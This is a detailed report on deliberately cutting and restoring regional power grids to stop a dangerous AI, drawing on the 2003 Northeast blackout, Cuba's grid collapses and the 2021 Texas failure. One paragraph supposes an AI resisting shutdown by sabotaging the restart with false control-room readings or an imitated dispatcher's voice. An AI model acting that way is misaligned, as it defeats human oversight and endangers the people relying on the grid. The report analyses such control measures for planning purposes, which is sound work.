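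The black-start unit is usually too small to supply a city, so operators first use it to start a larger plant. They send its power along a "cranking path", which FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) defines as a part of the transmission system that operators can isolate and energize to start other generators. American operators choose these paths in advance, because NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires each restoration plan to identify the black-start units, the cranking paths and the first switching steps.

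Large generators run badly with almost nothing to supply, so operators also have to connect customers, in small blocks. A common rule limits each block to about 5 percent of the generating capacity already running. Suppose a separately powered area, which engineers call an island, has 500 MW of generators with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. By the formula used earlier, connecting 25 MW makes the frequency initially fall at 60 × 25 / (2 × 4 × 500) = 0.375 Hz per second. On the 100 GW grid used earlier, the same 25 MW would make it fall 200 times more slowly.

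One generator in each island normally has the job of holding the frequency at exactly 60 Hz, and the others share changes in load with it. Few plants do this job on a normal grid. A Texas transmission company told FERC that it had had trouble with generators whose operators were unfamiliar with the job, and that nobody had a verified list of the plants that could do it.

Adding load in small blocks makes the restart slow. If operators have 100 MW of load connected and add 5 percent every ten minutes, they need 95 steps, or nearly 16 hours, to reach the 10 GW of the example region. If they build ten islands at once, each growing from 100 MW to 1 GW, they need 48 steps, or eight hours. Both figures are optimistic, because enough generators may not always be ready for the next block, and a large steam plant that has gone cold can take many hours to heat up. Staffing also limits the number of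 islands, since each one needs the full attention of one or two operators.

Operators then have to join the islands. Before closing a breaker between two of them, they match the islands' voltages, frequencies and cycle timing, which is called synchronizing. If one island runs at 60.0 Hz and the other at 60.1 Hz, their cycles line up once every ten seconds, and the breaker has to close very near that moment. Closing it at the wrong time sends a surge of current through both islands that can damage generators. Operators rarely do this on a normal day, so they learn it in training such as PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), which covers synchronizing islands and how new load affects frequency.

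### Help from a live neighbor

A restart is much easier if a neighboring grid still has power. Operators can energize lines from the border inward and use the neighbor's electricity to start their own plants. The neighbor's spinning machines also steady the frequency, so operators can reconnect demand in larger blocks. The main limits are the capacity of the lines at the border and how much power the neighbor can spare.

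A regional cut against an AI would normally leave a powered grid on at least one side of the blacked-out region. Texas would be in a weaker position because its grid is not synchronized with any other. In 2021 its direct-current links to its neighbors had a capacity of about 1,220 MW, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*. One Texan company told FERC it could connect its black-start plant to a neighboring grid, start it there and then switch it back to Texas. Another said it had received power from Mexico under a verbal agreement, with no guaranteed amount.

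### What goes wrong

Islands are fragile because few spinning machines hold them steady. FERC warned that a minor disturbance could trip the generators in an island and force operators to start over.

The surge in demand when power returns can cause such a disturbance. At 180 percent of normal load, the figure in South Africa's code for a two-hour cut, a block that operators expected to draw 25 MW would draw 45 MW, or 9 percent of the 500 MW island's capacity. Operators have to plan smaller blocks the longer the power has been off, at least for the first several hours.

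Connecting too little load causes high voltage. A long transmission line stores electric charge, and when it carries little power, the voltage rises higher at its far end than at its near end. Generators can limit this rise, but a single small unit at the end of a long line may not be able to limit it enough. Operators therefore energize as few lines as they can and connect some customers along the way.

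Restarting a grid also requires working switches. During a blackout, the breakers and relays in a substation run on batteries, which often last around eight hours. Once the batteries are flat, control room staff can no longer monitor or operate the substation remotely, and a crew has to drive there with a generator. In a large region this could mean hundreds of visits, on roads where the traffic lights are out.

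Telephones fail for similar reasons. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) found that black-start plants mostly used landlines, email and web-based systems to reach their fuel suppliers. Only one plant reported having a satellite link as backup. Some Texas companies told FERC they did not know whom to call at the gas companies in an emergency.

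The gas supply is probably the most serious weakness in restarting grids that depend on it. In Texas, most facilities that produce and process gas run on grid electricity, and gas companies told FERC that only a few of theirs had backup power. Pipelines depend less on the grid. One company said that 97 percent of the compressor stations on its main lines burn gas to drive their compressors and have backup generators. But pipelines are soon of little use if no gas is entering them. NERC found no analysis to support the common industry assumption that gas would keep flowing through the early stages of a restart.

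Grid operators try to restore power to each nuclear reactor as soon as they can, even though it will supply none itself for a day or more. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity. Emergency diesel generators supply it at first, typically with about a week's fuel. The plant's operators need a reliable outside supply before they restart the reactor, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, can build up after the shutdown and delay the restart further.

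### What the reviews of restart plans found

FERC and NERC reviewed American grid restoration plans in 2016 and followed up in 2018 with a study of black-start units. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* reported that the 2018 study found that grid operators had enough of these units but advised the industry to deal with its dependence on single fuels.

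Texas came close to needing its black-start units in February 2021. At about 1:45 a.m. on February 15, when the risk of a total blackout was greatest, six of the 28 units could not deliver their full power, according to NERC. Four had failed or would not start, and two were running below their rating, which removed 14 percent of the units' combined 1,711 MW. Over the whole storm, 82 percent of the units had an outage, a failed start or a loss of output. These problems did not all happen at once, so the 14 percent figure is the better guide to what operators would have faced that night, though the shortfall could easily have grown after a collapse. All 28 units used gas as their main fuel.

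These failures prompted the 2023 study, for which FERC and NERC staff questioned nine electricity and gas companies in Texas. The grid operator, ERCOT, had shown with simulations that it had bought enough black-start capacity, but FERC noted that the simulations assumed an uninterrupted gas supply during the blackout. They therefore left out the most likely problem, a loss of gas supply.

Oil stored at the plant is the usual backup fuel. ERCOT planned to require enough for 72 hours at full output, starting in 2024, with exemptions if it could not find enough units. Some plants already kept enough for 96 hours. Several companies said they burned oil faster than trucks could replace it, and one needed between 7 and 20 days to refill its tanks. One company had a unit that either had to run on gas before switching to oil or needed outside power to start on oil, so its oil might be useless in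 a blackout.

The compulsory test does not show whether a unit can start another plant, because it ends when the unit has energized a dead conductor at its substation. A fuller test goes on to energize the transmission line and start the next plant. The companies that had done extra tests used the results to improve their plans. FERC recommended also testing whether dual-fuel units can start entirely on oil.

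The rest of the country has similar problems. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 black-start units in the eastern grid, totaling about 19,000 MW, had outages. When NERC surveyed plants in the eastern and western grids, 42 percent of the 79 respondents lacked a firm contract for fuel, delivery, or both. Only three of the 11 organizations that coordinate restoration said they require a minimum amount of backup fuel, ranging from 12 to 16 hours' worth.

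Both studies focused on extreme cold, which a government choosing when to cut power would presumably avoid. Milder weather would prevent frozen valves and wellheads, but it would not restore electricity to a gas plant or phone service to a fuel supplier.

### Cuba's repeated collapses

Cuba has restarted its national grid more often than almost any other country. The grid collapsed on October 18, 2024, after the Antonio Guiteras power station, one of the country's largest, shut down. Operators had restored only a small part of the system when it collapsed again the next morning. It failed again that weekend, and they needed about four days to reconnect the country.

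The pattern returned in 2026, when fuel was even scarcer. On July 6 the grid collapsed at 12:17 p.m. Most of the country was still dark the next morning (Vasquez, 2026, *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse*). The state utility said it was building islands from solar, hydro and engine-driven generators, which are easy to start (Cuarto Poder, 2026, *Conectaron el sistema electroenergético cubano*). That restart took almost 48 hours. On July 10 the grid collapsed for the second time in a week (ABC Color, 2026, *Cuba restaura el Sistema Electroenergético tras su segunda caída nacional*).

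*Reportan nueva caída total del Sistema Eléctrico Nacional*, from the Cuban radio station CMHW, describes the July 10 collapse and the first hours of the restart. At 3:55 p.m. a fault on a 220-kilovolt line split the grid in two, and by 4:30 all of it was dead. By 7:47 p.m. operators had two gas-fired units running, had energized four substations, and were preparing to start a unit at a larger plant nearby. Three more large units were ready to start but had to wait for power to reach them. Torres (2026), in *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*, reports that the utility announced it had reconnected the whole country by 6:30 a.m. on July 12, 38 hours after the collapse.

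Before that collapse, 11 of Cuba's 16 thermal generating units were already out of service, and most of the small diesel and fuel-oil engines had no fuel. Those engines would have been good black-start units. Without them, the islands grew slowly, and the reconnected grid had so little reserve capacity that losing a single line could bring it down. A lack of fuel had also slowed the restart in March, which took 29 and a half hours, according to América TeVé's *Cuba restablece el SEN tras 29 horas de apagón*.

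Most Cuban homes could still be without power after the grid was reconnected. After a large partial collapse on March 4, operators reconnected the whole grid at 5:01 the next morning. Two hours later it was supplying only 590 MW, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Cuban Electricity System Reconnected After Failure, Amid US Blockade* (2026), which relied on the energy ministry. Demand later that month was about 2,300 MW.

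The same thing happened in September. Mendoza (2026) counted the September 18 failure as the year's eighth national blackout (*Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse*), though counts differ between outlets, partly because some include the partial collapse in March. The utility declared the grid connected the next day, but live transmission lines do not mean electricity in people's homes (Marquez, 2026, *Electrical Grid Restored Across Cuba, Claims UNE*). Just before the collapse, the utility had expected to have 1,110 MW available for an evening demand of around 3,200 MW (Outlook India, *Cuba Faces Fresh Nationwide Blackout After Total Grid Collapse, Millions Lose Power*).

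A rich region with healthy power stations and neighboring grids that still have power should do far better than Cuba. Cuba's experience is a more useful guide to restarting a grid at the end of a long cut, when fuel has run low and crews are tired.

### Restarting after a deliberate cut

Planning would remove some of these difficulties. Operators could shut power stations down in a planned order, which protects the equipment. They could also fill the fuel tanks and send crews with portable generators to the main substations beforehand, and keep power flowing to reactors, gas facilities and the plants they would need first. These preparations would take many people and at least a day or two, which would make it harder to keep the cut secret from the AI.

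If the cut lasted for days, much of the preparation for a restart would be lost. Substation batteries would go flat unless crews kept recharging them. Control rooms, telephone exchanges and reactors without a live line would be using up their diesel. An idle black-start unit burns no fuel, but it might freeze in winter because its heaters normally run on grid power. NERC found no clear criteria in restoration plans for how long a unit can sit idle below freezing before it needs extra protection.

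Operators would also have to keep large data centers off the grid while restarting it. A site running on its own generators may switch back to grid power automatically when it detects a normal voltage. If 300 MW of computers returned at once to a 500 MW island, the frequency would start falling at 4.5 Hz per second, and the island would almost certainly collapse. Opening the site's breakers first would prevent this and also keep grid power from the AI's hardware.

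An AI might sabotage the restart, though this is conjecture and there is no known case. An AI still running on backup power, or in another region, might feed false readings to a control room or imitate a dispatcher's voice on the phone. Tripping just one generator at the wrong moment can bring down an island of restored power. Crews could guard against this by working the breakers by hand and confirming every order by radio, but that would slow the restart. An AI whose own chips had lost power might equally have good reason not to interfere.

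## The Northeast blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. They had been using 61,800 MW, about a tenth of the load on the eastern grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the blackout to the loss of a few power lines in northern Ohio and to a control room where the alarms had failed without the operators noticing. No one had deliberately cut the power or tampered with the controls.

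### From Ohio to New York

FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, was importing about a fifth of its power that afternoon, partly because a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie had shut down at 1:31 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The main computer that ran the alarms failed at 2:41 and the backup at 2:54. The company's computer staff knew about these failures, but for more than an hour its grid operators did not realize that their information was out of date. They discounted other people's warnings of growing problems because the old readings looked normal.

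The regional grid operator, MISO, had software that should have shown how close northern Ohio was to trouble. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a fault, then forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch.

Electricity divides among all available paths, so when one line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the others. The extra current heats the wires and makes them sag. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three of the 345-kilovolt lines supplying the Cleveland and Akron area touched trees and disconnected, and the smaller lines around them began to overload. A fourth large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected at 4:05:57.

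After the loss of Sammis-Star, the grid collapsed in about six minutes, faster than anyone could respond. More large lines in Ohio disconnected at about 4:09. In the nine seconds after 4:10:36, lines across Michigan disconnected, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 4:12 this separated area had split into several pieces, and most of it was dark.

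### Why nobody controlled where it stopped

How far the blackout spread depended on thousands of relays, each of which measured conditions at one line or generator and disconnected it to prevent damage. Some relays far from Ohio responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit nearby. Parts of the grid that happened to generate about as much power as they used stayed on. One was in western New York, around the large hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River, and operators later used it to restart much of New York and Ontario.

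This makes a planned regional cut harder than the earlier calculations suggest, because they covered only the balance between a region's generation and its load. Power also passes through regions on its way elsewhere. Suppose a region takes in 3 GW from the west and sends out 3 GW to the east. Its net flow is zero, so disconnecting it would hardly change the frequency. But the 3 GW would shift to the lines around it, and if those were already heavily loaded, they could start to fail as Ohio's did. Operators would first have to reduce that flow by lowering output at power stations to the west and raising it at those to the east.

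The investigators' simulations suggested that deliberately shedding about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, 2.4 percent of what was eventually lost, would have prevented the 2003 blackout if done before the Sammis-Star line failed. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know this was necessary. The Task Force was also concerned that operators who did know might hesitate, so it recommended protecting those who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. An operator told to black out a region because of an AI would have much more reason to hesitate, since no such guidelines exist for that situation.

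### Getting the power back

Most of the load returned within a day, but the last part took much longer. ICF Consulting, which estimated the blackout's cost soon afterward, collected NERC's announcements on the restoration. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* gives the times for New York City, where the power failed at about 4:10 p.m.

| Time since the blackout began | Progress |
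|---|---|
| About 12 hours | Some New York City neighborhoods have power |
| About 19 hours | 48,600 MW restored, 79 percent of the loss |
| About 29 hours | All of New York City has power |
| About 43 hours | NERC reports that "virtually all customers" have power |
| Up to 4 days | The last parts of the United States have power |
| More than a week | Rolling blackouts end in Ontario |

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the longest outages in the United States at two days, and the final report raised that to four.

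Nuclear power was one reason Ontario took so long to restore power. Nine American reactors shut down automatically, and so did most of Ontario's. Four Ontario reactors reduced their output without shutting down and could reconnect within hours. The others had to wait, partly for the xenon in their cores to decay. The Task Force asked the province's two nuclear operators to review their procedures and training for adjuster rods, which can help a reactor keep running as xenon builds up. It also recommended that Canada's nuclear regulator buy backup generation. Any agency supervising a deliberate blackout would need to have its own backup generation in place beforehand.

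### Water, transport, hospitals and public order

Tall buildings quickly lost water. In New York, pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Cleveland's pumping stations also lost power, and Detroit's water utility told about four million people to boil their water until August 18, well after most of them had electricity again. When pipes lose pressure, dirty water can seep in, so a utility has to flush and test the system before the water is safe to drink.

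All 11,600 of New York's traffic signals went out, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*, and police and volunteers directed traffic. Several hundred thousand subway passengers had to leave stopped trains or dark stations. Rescuers freed people from elevators about 800 times, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. The blackout began late on a weekday afternoon, when many people were away from home. A government could avoid that by cutting power at night, when fewer people are in trains and elevators, but more of those who depend on medical equipment would be asleep.

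Hospitals had generators, but many of their patients who used electric medical equipment at home had no backup power. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, examined New York City's emergency calls and the admissions at one large hospital, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. Ambulance calls for breathing and heart problems rose, and people came to the hospital because their breathing devices had stopped. A later survey by the city found that 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, rising to nearly 17 percent in some neighborhoods.

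Even short power cuts may send more people to hospital. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of Americans on Medicare in 2018, found no length of outage below which the effect disappeared. Outages of a single hour were linked to more admissions. But the researchers expected a larger effect in counties where more people use medical equipment at home and found a smaller one, which makes the cause less clear.

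New York stayed calm in 2003, with little looting, although the power was off slightly longer than in the city's previous general blackout, in July 1977. During that blackout, people looted and burned stores across several neighborhoods, and the police made more than 3,000 arrests. The difference makes it hard to predict how people would behave in another blackout.

### Ninety deaths or six

The city's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90. *The power of power* (Simply Statistics, 2012) points out that the official count includes only deaths that someone identified as related to the disaster.

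Anderson and Bell compared the number of people who died in New York on August 14 and 15 with the number a statistical model would have predicted. They fitted the model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005. In simplified form, it is

log(expected deaths) = long-term trend + season + day of the week + weather + β × B,

where B is 1 on the two days of the blackout and 0 on every other day. The model estimates β from how far deaths on those two days differed from what the other terms predict. The proportional increase is e^β − 1, which came to 28 percent. An excess of 90 deaths at 28 percent implies that about 320 people would have died over the two days anyway. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 18, so an excess of 90 is very unlikely to be luck.

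According to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*, 12 of the extra deaths were accidents, 38 were from heart and circulatory disease, 3 were respiratory, and 37 had other medical causes. The number of respiratory deaths is surprisingly low given how many people went to hospital with breathing problems, perhaps because most of them got there in time.

The estimate of about 90 extra deaths is very uncertain. Anderson and Bell estimate that deaths from disease rose by 25.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.7 to 40.5 percent. Scaling the 78 extra disease deaths to this interval gives a range of about 36 to 125. They estimate that accidental deaths rose by 122.1 percent, with an interval of 27.6 to 286.8 percent, or roughly 3 to 28 extra deaths. Even the low ends add up to about 39 deaths, several times the official count.

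Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. They should have dropped below normal if the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who had a few days to live, so this suggests it did more than that. Heat does not seem to explain the whole increase either. Temperatures that day were in the 90s Fahrenheit, but the model adjusts for the weather, and deaths rose more than they did on equally hot days when the power was on. Air pollution is harder to rule out because the monitors had no electricity. The data include only two days of blackout, so β would also include the effects of anything else unusual about those days.

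The 28 percent figure also understates the danger during the blackout, because it covers 48 hours and New York was without power for about 29 of them. If all 90 deaths occurred in those 29 hours, the death rate during that time was about 46 percent above normal.

That rate probably doesn't apply to small outages. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites increases of 2 to 6 percent after smaller outages in New York between 2002 and 2014. When only a few blocks lose power, people can walk to an open pharmacy, and ambulances aren't stuck in citywide traffic. This is a reason to cut power to one site or neighborhood rather than a region, even considering only the people who would lose power either way.

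Anderson and Bell's estimate covers only New York City, which had about 8 million of the 50 million people affected. The death toll across the region was probably higher, but the city's death rate is a poor guide to the rate in an Ohio suburb with no subway and few tall buildings.

### What it cost

The Task Force put the cost to the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. It took the range from ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a summary by a trade group for large industrial electricity customers. ELCON did not make an estimate of its own but collected those of others:

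| Estimate by | Amount | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson Economic Group | $4.5 to $8.2 billion | Added up lost income, spoiled goods and extra costs |
| Department of Energy | About $6 billion | Gave a total in a conference presentation |
| ICF Consulting | $6.8 to $10.3 billion | Multiplied unserved energy by a value per MWh |
| Ohio Manufacturers' Association | $1.08 billion, for Ohio factories only | Surveyed its members |

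Anderson Economic Group's estimate is the most useful because it separates the kinds of loss. The group estimated that workers and investors lost $4.2 billion in income, about two-thirds of its middle estimate of $6.4 billion for the total. It put utilities' costs at $1 to $2 billion, spoiled or lost goods at $380 million to $940 million, and extra government spending on things like overtime and emergency services at $15 to $100 million. The group finished its paper on August 19, five days after the blackout began, so it could not have used much data on what happened.

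ICF worked from electricity instead. It assumed a path for the restoration that fitted NERC's announcements, which gives 918,800 MWh of unserved energy in all. It then valued each megawatt-hour at 80 to 120 times the retail price of $93:

918,800 × $93 × 80 = $6.8 billion, and 918,800 × $93 × 120 = $10.3 billion.

The multiple came largely from the 1977 New York blackout, which cost $4.11 per kilowatt-hour, about 120 times the retail price of 3.4 cents. But 84 percent of that cost was indirect, including damage from looting and arson. The 2003 blackout had little of either, so ICF's upper figure is probably too high. ICF also counted the load lost in Ontario, although the Task Force presents the range as a cost to the United States.

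The output method used earlier gives a lower figure, roughly $3.4 billion. The electricity that went undelivered equals about 15 hours of the blackout at its full extent, and the figure is what 50 million people would have produced in that time at the average American rate. It is fairly close to Anderson Economic Group's estimate of $4.2 billion in lost income.

Factories stayed shut for longer than their power was off. Every Ohio manufacturer that responded to the association's survey had shut down completely, for an average of 36 hours and at an average cost of nearly $88,000 per company. In Canada, economic output in August was 0.7 percent lower, people worked 18.9 million fewer hours, and Ontario's factories shipped C$2.3 billion less. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler restarted their affected American plants the following Monday and expected to make up most of their lost production,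 according to the Sun Journal (2003).

ICF thought the same blackout would have cost considerably more if terrorists had caused it. In its simulation of an attack on California's grid, tourism suffered the largest losses, because nervous people avoided traveling even after the power was back. People might react the same way if a government announced that it had blacked out a region to stop a dangerous AI, especially if it could not say whether the AI was gone.

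## The Texas grid failure of February 2021

During a hard freeze in February 2021, Texas grid operators cut power to millions of customers to keep the grid from collapsing, and some customers had no power for days. At its peak the cut reached 20 GW, twice the load of the 10 GW example region. Together with smaller cuts in neighboring states, it was the largest deliberate power cut in American history, according to NERC, which investigated it jointly with FERC.

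### Frozen wells and power stations

Arctic air reached Texas on February 8, as forecasters had warned. Ice stopped wind turbines. Some gas wells froze, and owners shut others to prevent damage. By February 17, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average.

Heating pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on Sunday, February 14. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had forecast a winter peak of 57,700 MW, according to T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical*. Power stations met that peak, but between about 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. Texas lost another 6,000 MW of generation, more than half of it to frozen equipment. By morning it was 4°F in Dallas, where the normal low for the date is 39°F.

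NERC attributed 44 percent of the generator failures in Texas and neighboring states to freezing and 31 percent to fuel problems, mostly a shortage of gas. In 81 percent of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum that the owner had said the plant could withstand. After a similar freeze in 2011, FERC and NERC had urged owners to protect their plants from the cold.

For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation in Texas was unavailable, nearly half the record winter demand. S&P Global (2021) reports that 52,277 MW was forced offline at one point, but this is a peak and appears to include each plant's full rating. NERC's 34,000 MW average includes only what plants could have produced in that weather, which for a wind farm might be a fifth of its rating.

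### Forty minutes on February 15

The grid's frequency began to fall shortly after midnight. ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed to switch off in an emergency, but that was not enough. At 1:20 a.m. its control room staff, who have standing authority to order cuts, told utilities to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand. Power stations kept failing, and the staff issued four more orders.

| Time | Frequency | New cut ordered | Total ordered |
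|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Above 59.7 Hz and rising | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on the protective relays of generators supplying about 17,000 MW. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected those generators. The frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz, at 1:54. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds in total, which left 4 minutes and 37 seconds on the timer, the figure in the headline of KERA News' *Texas' Power Grid Was 4 Minutes And 37 Seconds Away From Collapsing* (2021).

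Some engineers suspected ERCOT of using that number to distract people from its handling of the storm. Gene Wolf, a retired utility engineer who writes for T&D World, had wondered the same thing, but he checked ERCOT's account against readings from an independent sensor network and concluded that the grid had come within minutes of collapse. He appears to be wrong, however, that automatic relays cut about 6,500 MW of load, because NERC puts the automatic cut at 276 MW. The manual orders of 1:50 and 1:55 add up to exactly 6,500 MW, so he probably mislabeled them.

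Losing 17,000 MW would very likely have brought down the rest of the grid. The spinning machines held between 254 and 349 gigawatt-seconds of energy during the emergency. At 300 gigawatt-seconds, the formula used earlier gives an initial fall in frequency of 60 × 17 / (2 × 300) = 1.7 Hz per second. Texas reserves at least 25 percent of its load for automatic relays to cut, or about 15,400 MW of the 61,600 MW then connected. Even if all the relays had worked, they might not have made up for the lost generation. NERC says only that the loss could have caused a total blackout.

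The episode also shows how quickly well-trained control room staff can shed load. ERCOT ordered 9,500 MW of cuts in 15 minutes, and the load on the grid fell by about 6,800 MW between 1:55 and 2:09. That is several times faster than the staged 5 GW cut worked out earlier. On a grid with enough generation, though, power stations would have to reduce their output by nearly 500 MW a minute to match the falling load. ERCOT's staff could also use the grid's frequency to decide when to act, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for a dangerous AI.

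### Weeks or months in the dark

ERCOT, mainly through its chief executive, Bill Magness, claimed that a full collapse would have left Texas without power for weeks or months, but its estimates became shorter over time. On February 17, while many homes still had no power, Magness said blackouts "could have occurred for months", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas was "seconds and minutes" away from catastrophic monthslong blackouts, officials say* (2021). The following week he told state legislators "weeks, if not months", as S&P Global reported. A month later Magness (2021), in *Bill Magness Statement to US House and Energy Committee*, wrote of "several days or weeks". ERCOT's *Black Start* (2025) says a complete restart could take "multiple days to weeks".

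*Texas Energy Grid Was Within Minutes of Collapse* (Goddard, 2021) repeats the longest estimate of how long a total blackout could have lasted, quoting a Wall Street Journal report that attributes the figure of "weeks or even months" to the grid operators themselves.

Magness gave Congress two reasons: crews would have had to repair damaged equipment, and operators would have had to restore power in stages. Bernadette Johnson of the energy information company Enverus told the Texas Tribune that the physical damage alone could have taken months to repair. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) adds that crews would have had very limited communications.

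Damage is the weaker of the two reasons. Relays should prevent most of it, and after the 2003 collapse most of the load was back within a day. But restarting the Texas grid would have been harder than the 2003 recovery, because Texas had no synchronized neighbor to help it, several of its black-start units were not working properly, and gas was short. Even a perfect restart would have left about 34,000 MW of generation unavailable until the weather warmed. An outage of days to weeks is therefore plausible, but an outage of months seems plausible only where large equipment had been wrecked. A statewide estimate would need a simulation. NERC said that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread once automatic relays started cutting load.

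### Why the outages did not rotate

Rotating outages in Texas usually last less than 45 minutes in any one place. In 2021, many customers had no power for days because utilities had too few lines to rotate. Utilities did not want to cut lines that served hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and they had to reserve lines carrying a quarter of the load for relays to disconnect automatically. ERCOT ordered them to cut between 14 and 28 percent of the load on February 15 and 16.

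Suppose a utility has 100 lines of equal size. It reserves 25 for the relays and must keep 28 others off at any moment. If 40 of the remaining 47 serve something critical, the utility can rotate the cuts among only 35 lines, the 28 that are off and the seven that are not critical. Each is then off for four-fifths of the time, or about 56 of the 71 hours that the emergency cuts lasted. If all 47 are critical, the same 28 lines stay off throughout. Some Texas utilities cut lines reserved for the relays, which weakened the last automatic defense against a collapse.

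Whether a household kept its power could depend on what was nearby. The electrical workers' union interviewed an official in Austin who never lost power and thought this was because he lived near a fire station (IBEW, 2021). Two of his relatives lost theirs and moved in with him. If an order to black out a region spared critical customers, a data center on the same line as a hospital would also keep its power.

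Texas also suffered because its grid could import little power from its neighbors. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid to its north, cut customers off for only a little over four hours in total during the same storm. The Southwest Power Pool and MISO together imported nearly 13,000 MW from warmer states to the east, more than ten times what Texas could import.

### Gas supplies that needed electricity

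Gas production in Texas depends on grid electricity, but most of the production and processing sites that NERC surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical customers. When utilities cut power to such sites, gas production fell further, and power stations that were still working began to run short of gas. The union's article, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the cuts also hit compressor stations on gas pipelines. ERCOT tells utilities how much load to cut but does not choose the lines, so it had not anticipated this.

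This vicious circle worsened the emergency but did not start it, since gas production began to fall around February 7, a week before the first power cut. NERC concluded that the cuts "partially contributed" to the decline but could not determine how much, because ice was also bringing down power lines to gas sites.

NERC's figures on failed generators give a rough upper limit on how much generating capacity was lost because gas sites had their power cut. Fuel problems accounted for about 2,400 MW of lost capacity in ERCOT's territory at midnight, just before the cuts began, and 6,700 MW by 5 p.m. on February 16, when freezing accounted for 26,900 MW. Even if power cuts to gas sites had caused the entire increase of 4,300 MW, that would be only a tenth of all the capacity lost to unplanned failures at the time. The limit is rough because some plants may have regained fuel as others lost it.

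A deliberate cut could start the same process even in mild weather. If the blacked-out region produced gas, power stations outside it might run short of fuel within days, so the utilities would need to know which wells, processing plants and compressors to keep powered.

Water systems also failed. More than 14 million people in cities including Houston, San Antonio and Austin had to boil their water because pipes had broken and pumps had lost power. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

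### How many people lost power

More than two-thirds of Texans lost power that week, for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston study cited by BuzzFeed News. Other counts are lower. Klein and Silverstein's *Never Again* puts the number at over four million "premises" (homes and businesses), which would hold roughly 11 million people. NERC reported more than 4.5 million people but probably meant customers. The Houston figure is higher partly because it includes anyone who lost power at any time that week, whether a utility cut it or ice broke the line.

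The Houston study implies around 34 million person-days of outage across about 29 million Texans. The load-shedding order alone gives a lower estimate. ERCOT serves about 26 million people, and a fifth of them losing power for 71 hours would come to about 15 million person-days. That is probably too low, because it leaves out outages from ice damage. Homes also likely bore more than their share of the cuts, since hospitals and other critical customers kept their power.

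### The official count and the excess deaths

Texas's health department counted 246 storm-related deaths in 77 counties. According to Texas DSHS (2021), it searched death certificates, special forms for disaster deaths and informal reports, and counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm. The department classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible (Texas Tribune, 2022). The causes in the table are from Insurance Journal, and the last column is this report's judgment of how far each depended on the cold.

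| Cause | Deaths | Would it occur in a blackout in mild weather? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothermia | 161 | Very unlikely |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by lost oxygen or dialysis | 25 | Yes |
| Road accidents | 22 | Fewer, without ice |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | Some, mainly from generators |
| Fire | 10 | Some, mainly from candles |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 | Some |

BuzzFeed News estimated that the storm and outages killed 702 people in the week that ended on February 20, with a range of 426 to 978. It compared that week's deaths, excluding those from Covid-19, with the number expected from long-term and seasonal trends. Three outside experts who reviewed the work agreed that deaths had jumped. The state had confirmed 151 deaths at that point and told Texas Standard that its count was preliminary (*BuzzFeed report estimates winter storm deaths*). The state's final count is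 still far below the low end of BuzzFeed's range.

Most of the missing deaths were probably among people with chronic illnesses. Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week, and deaths from diabetes also rose, but emergency room visits for heart problems did not clearly surge. Many people seem to have died at home because they did not call for help or help could not reach them. Ambulance crews in Houston were also busy with patients who had missed dialysis because their clinics had no power.

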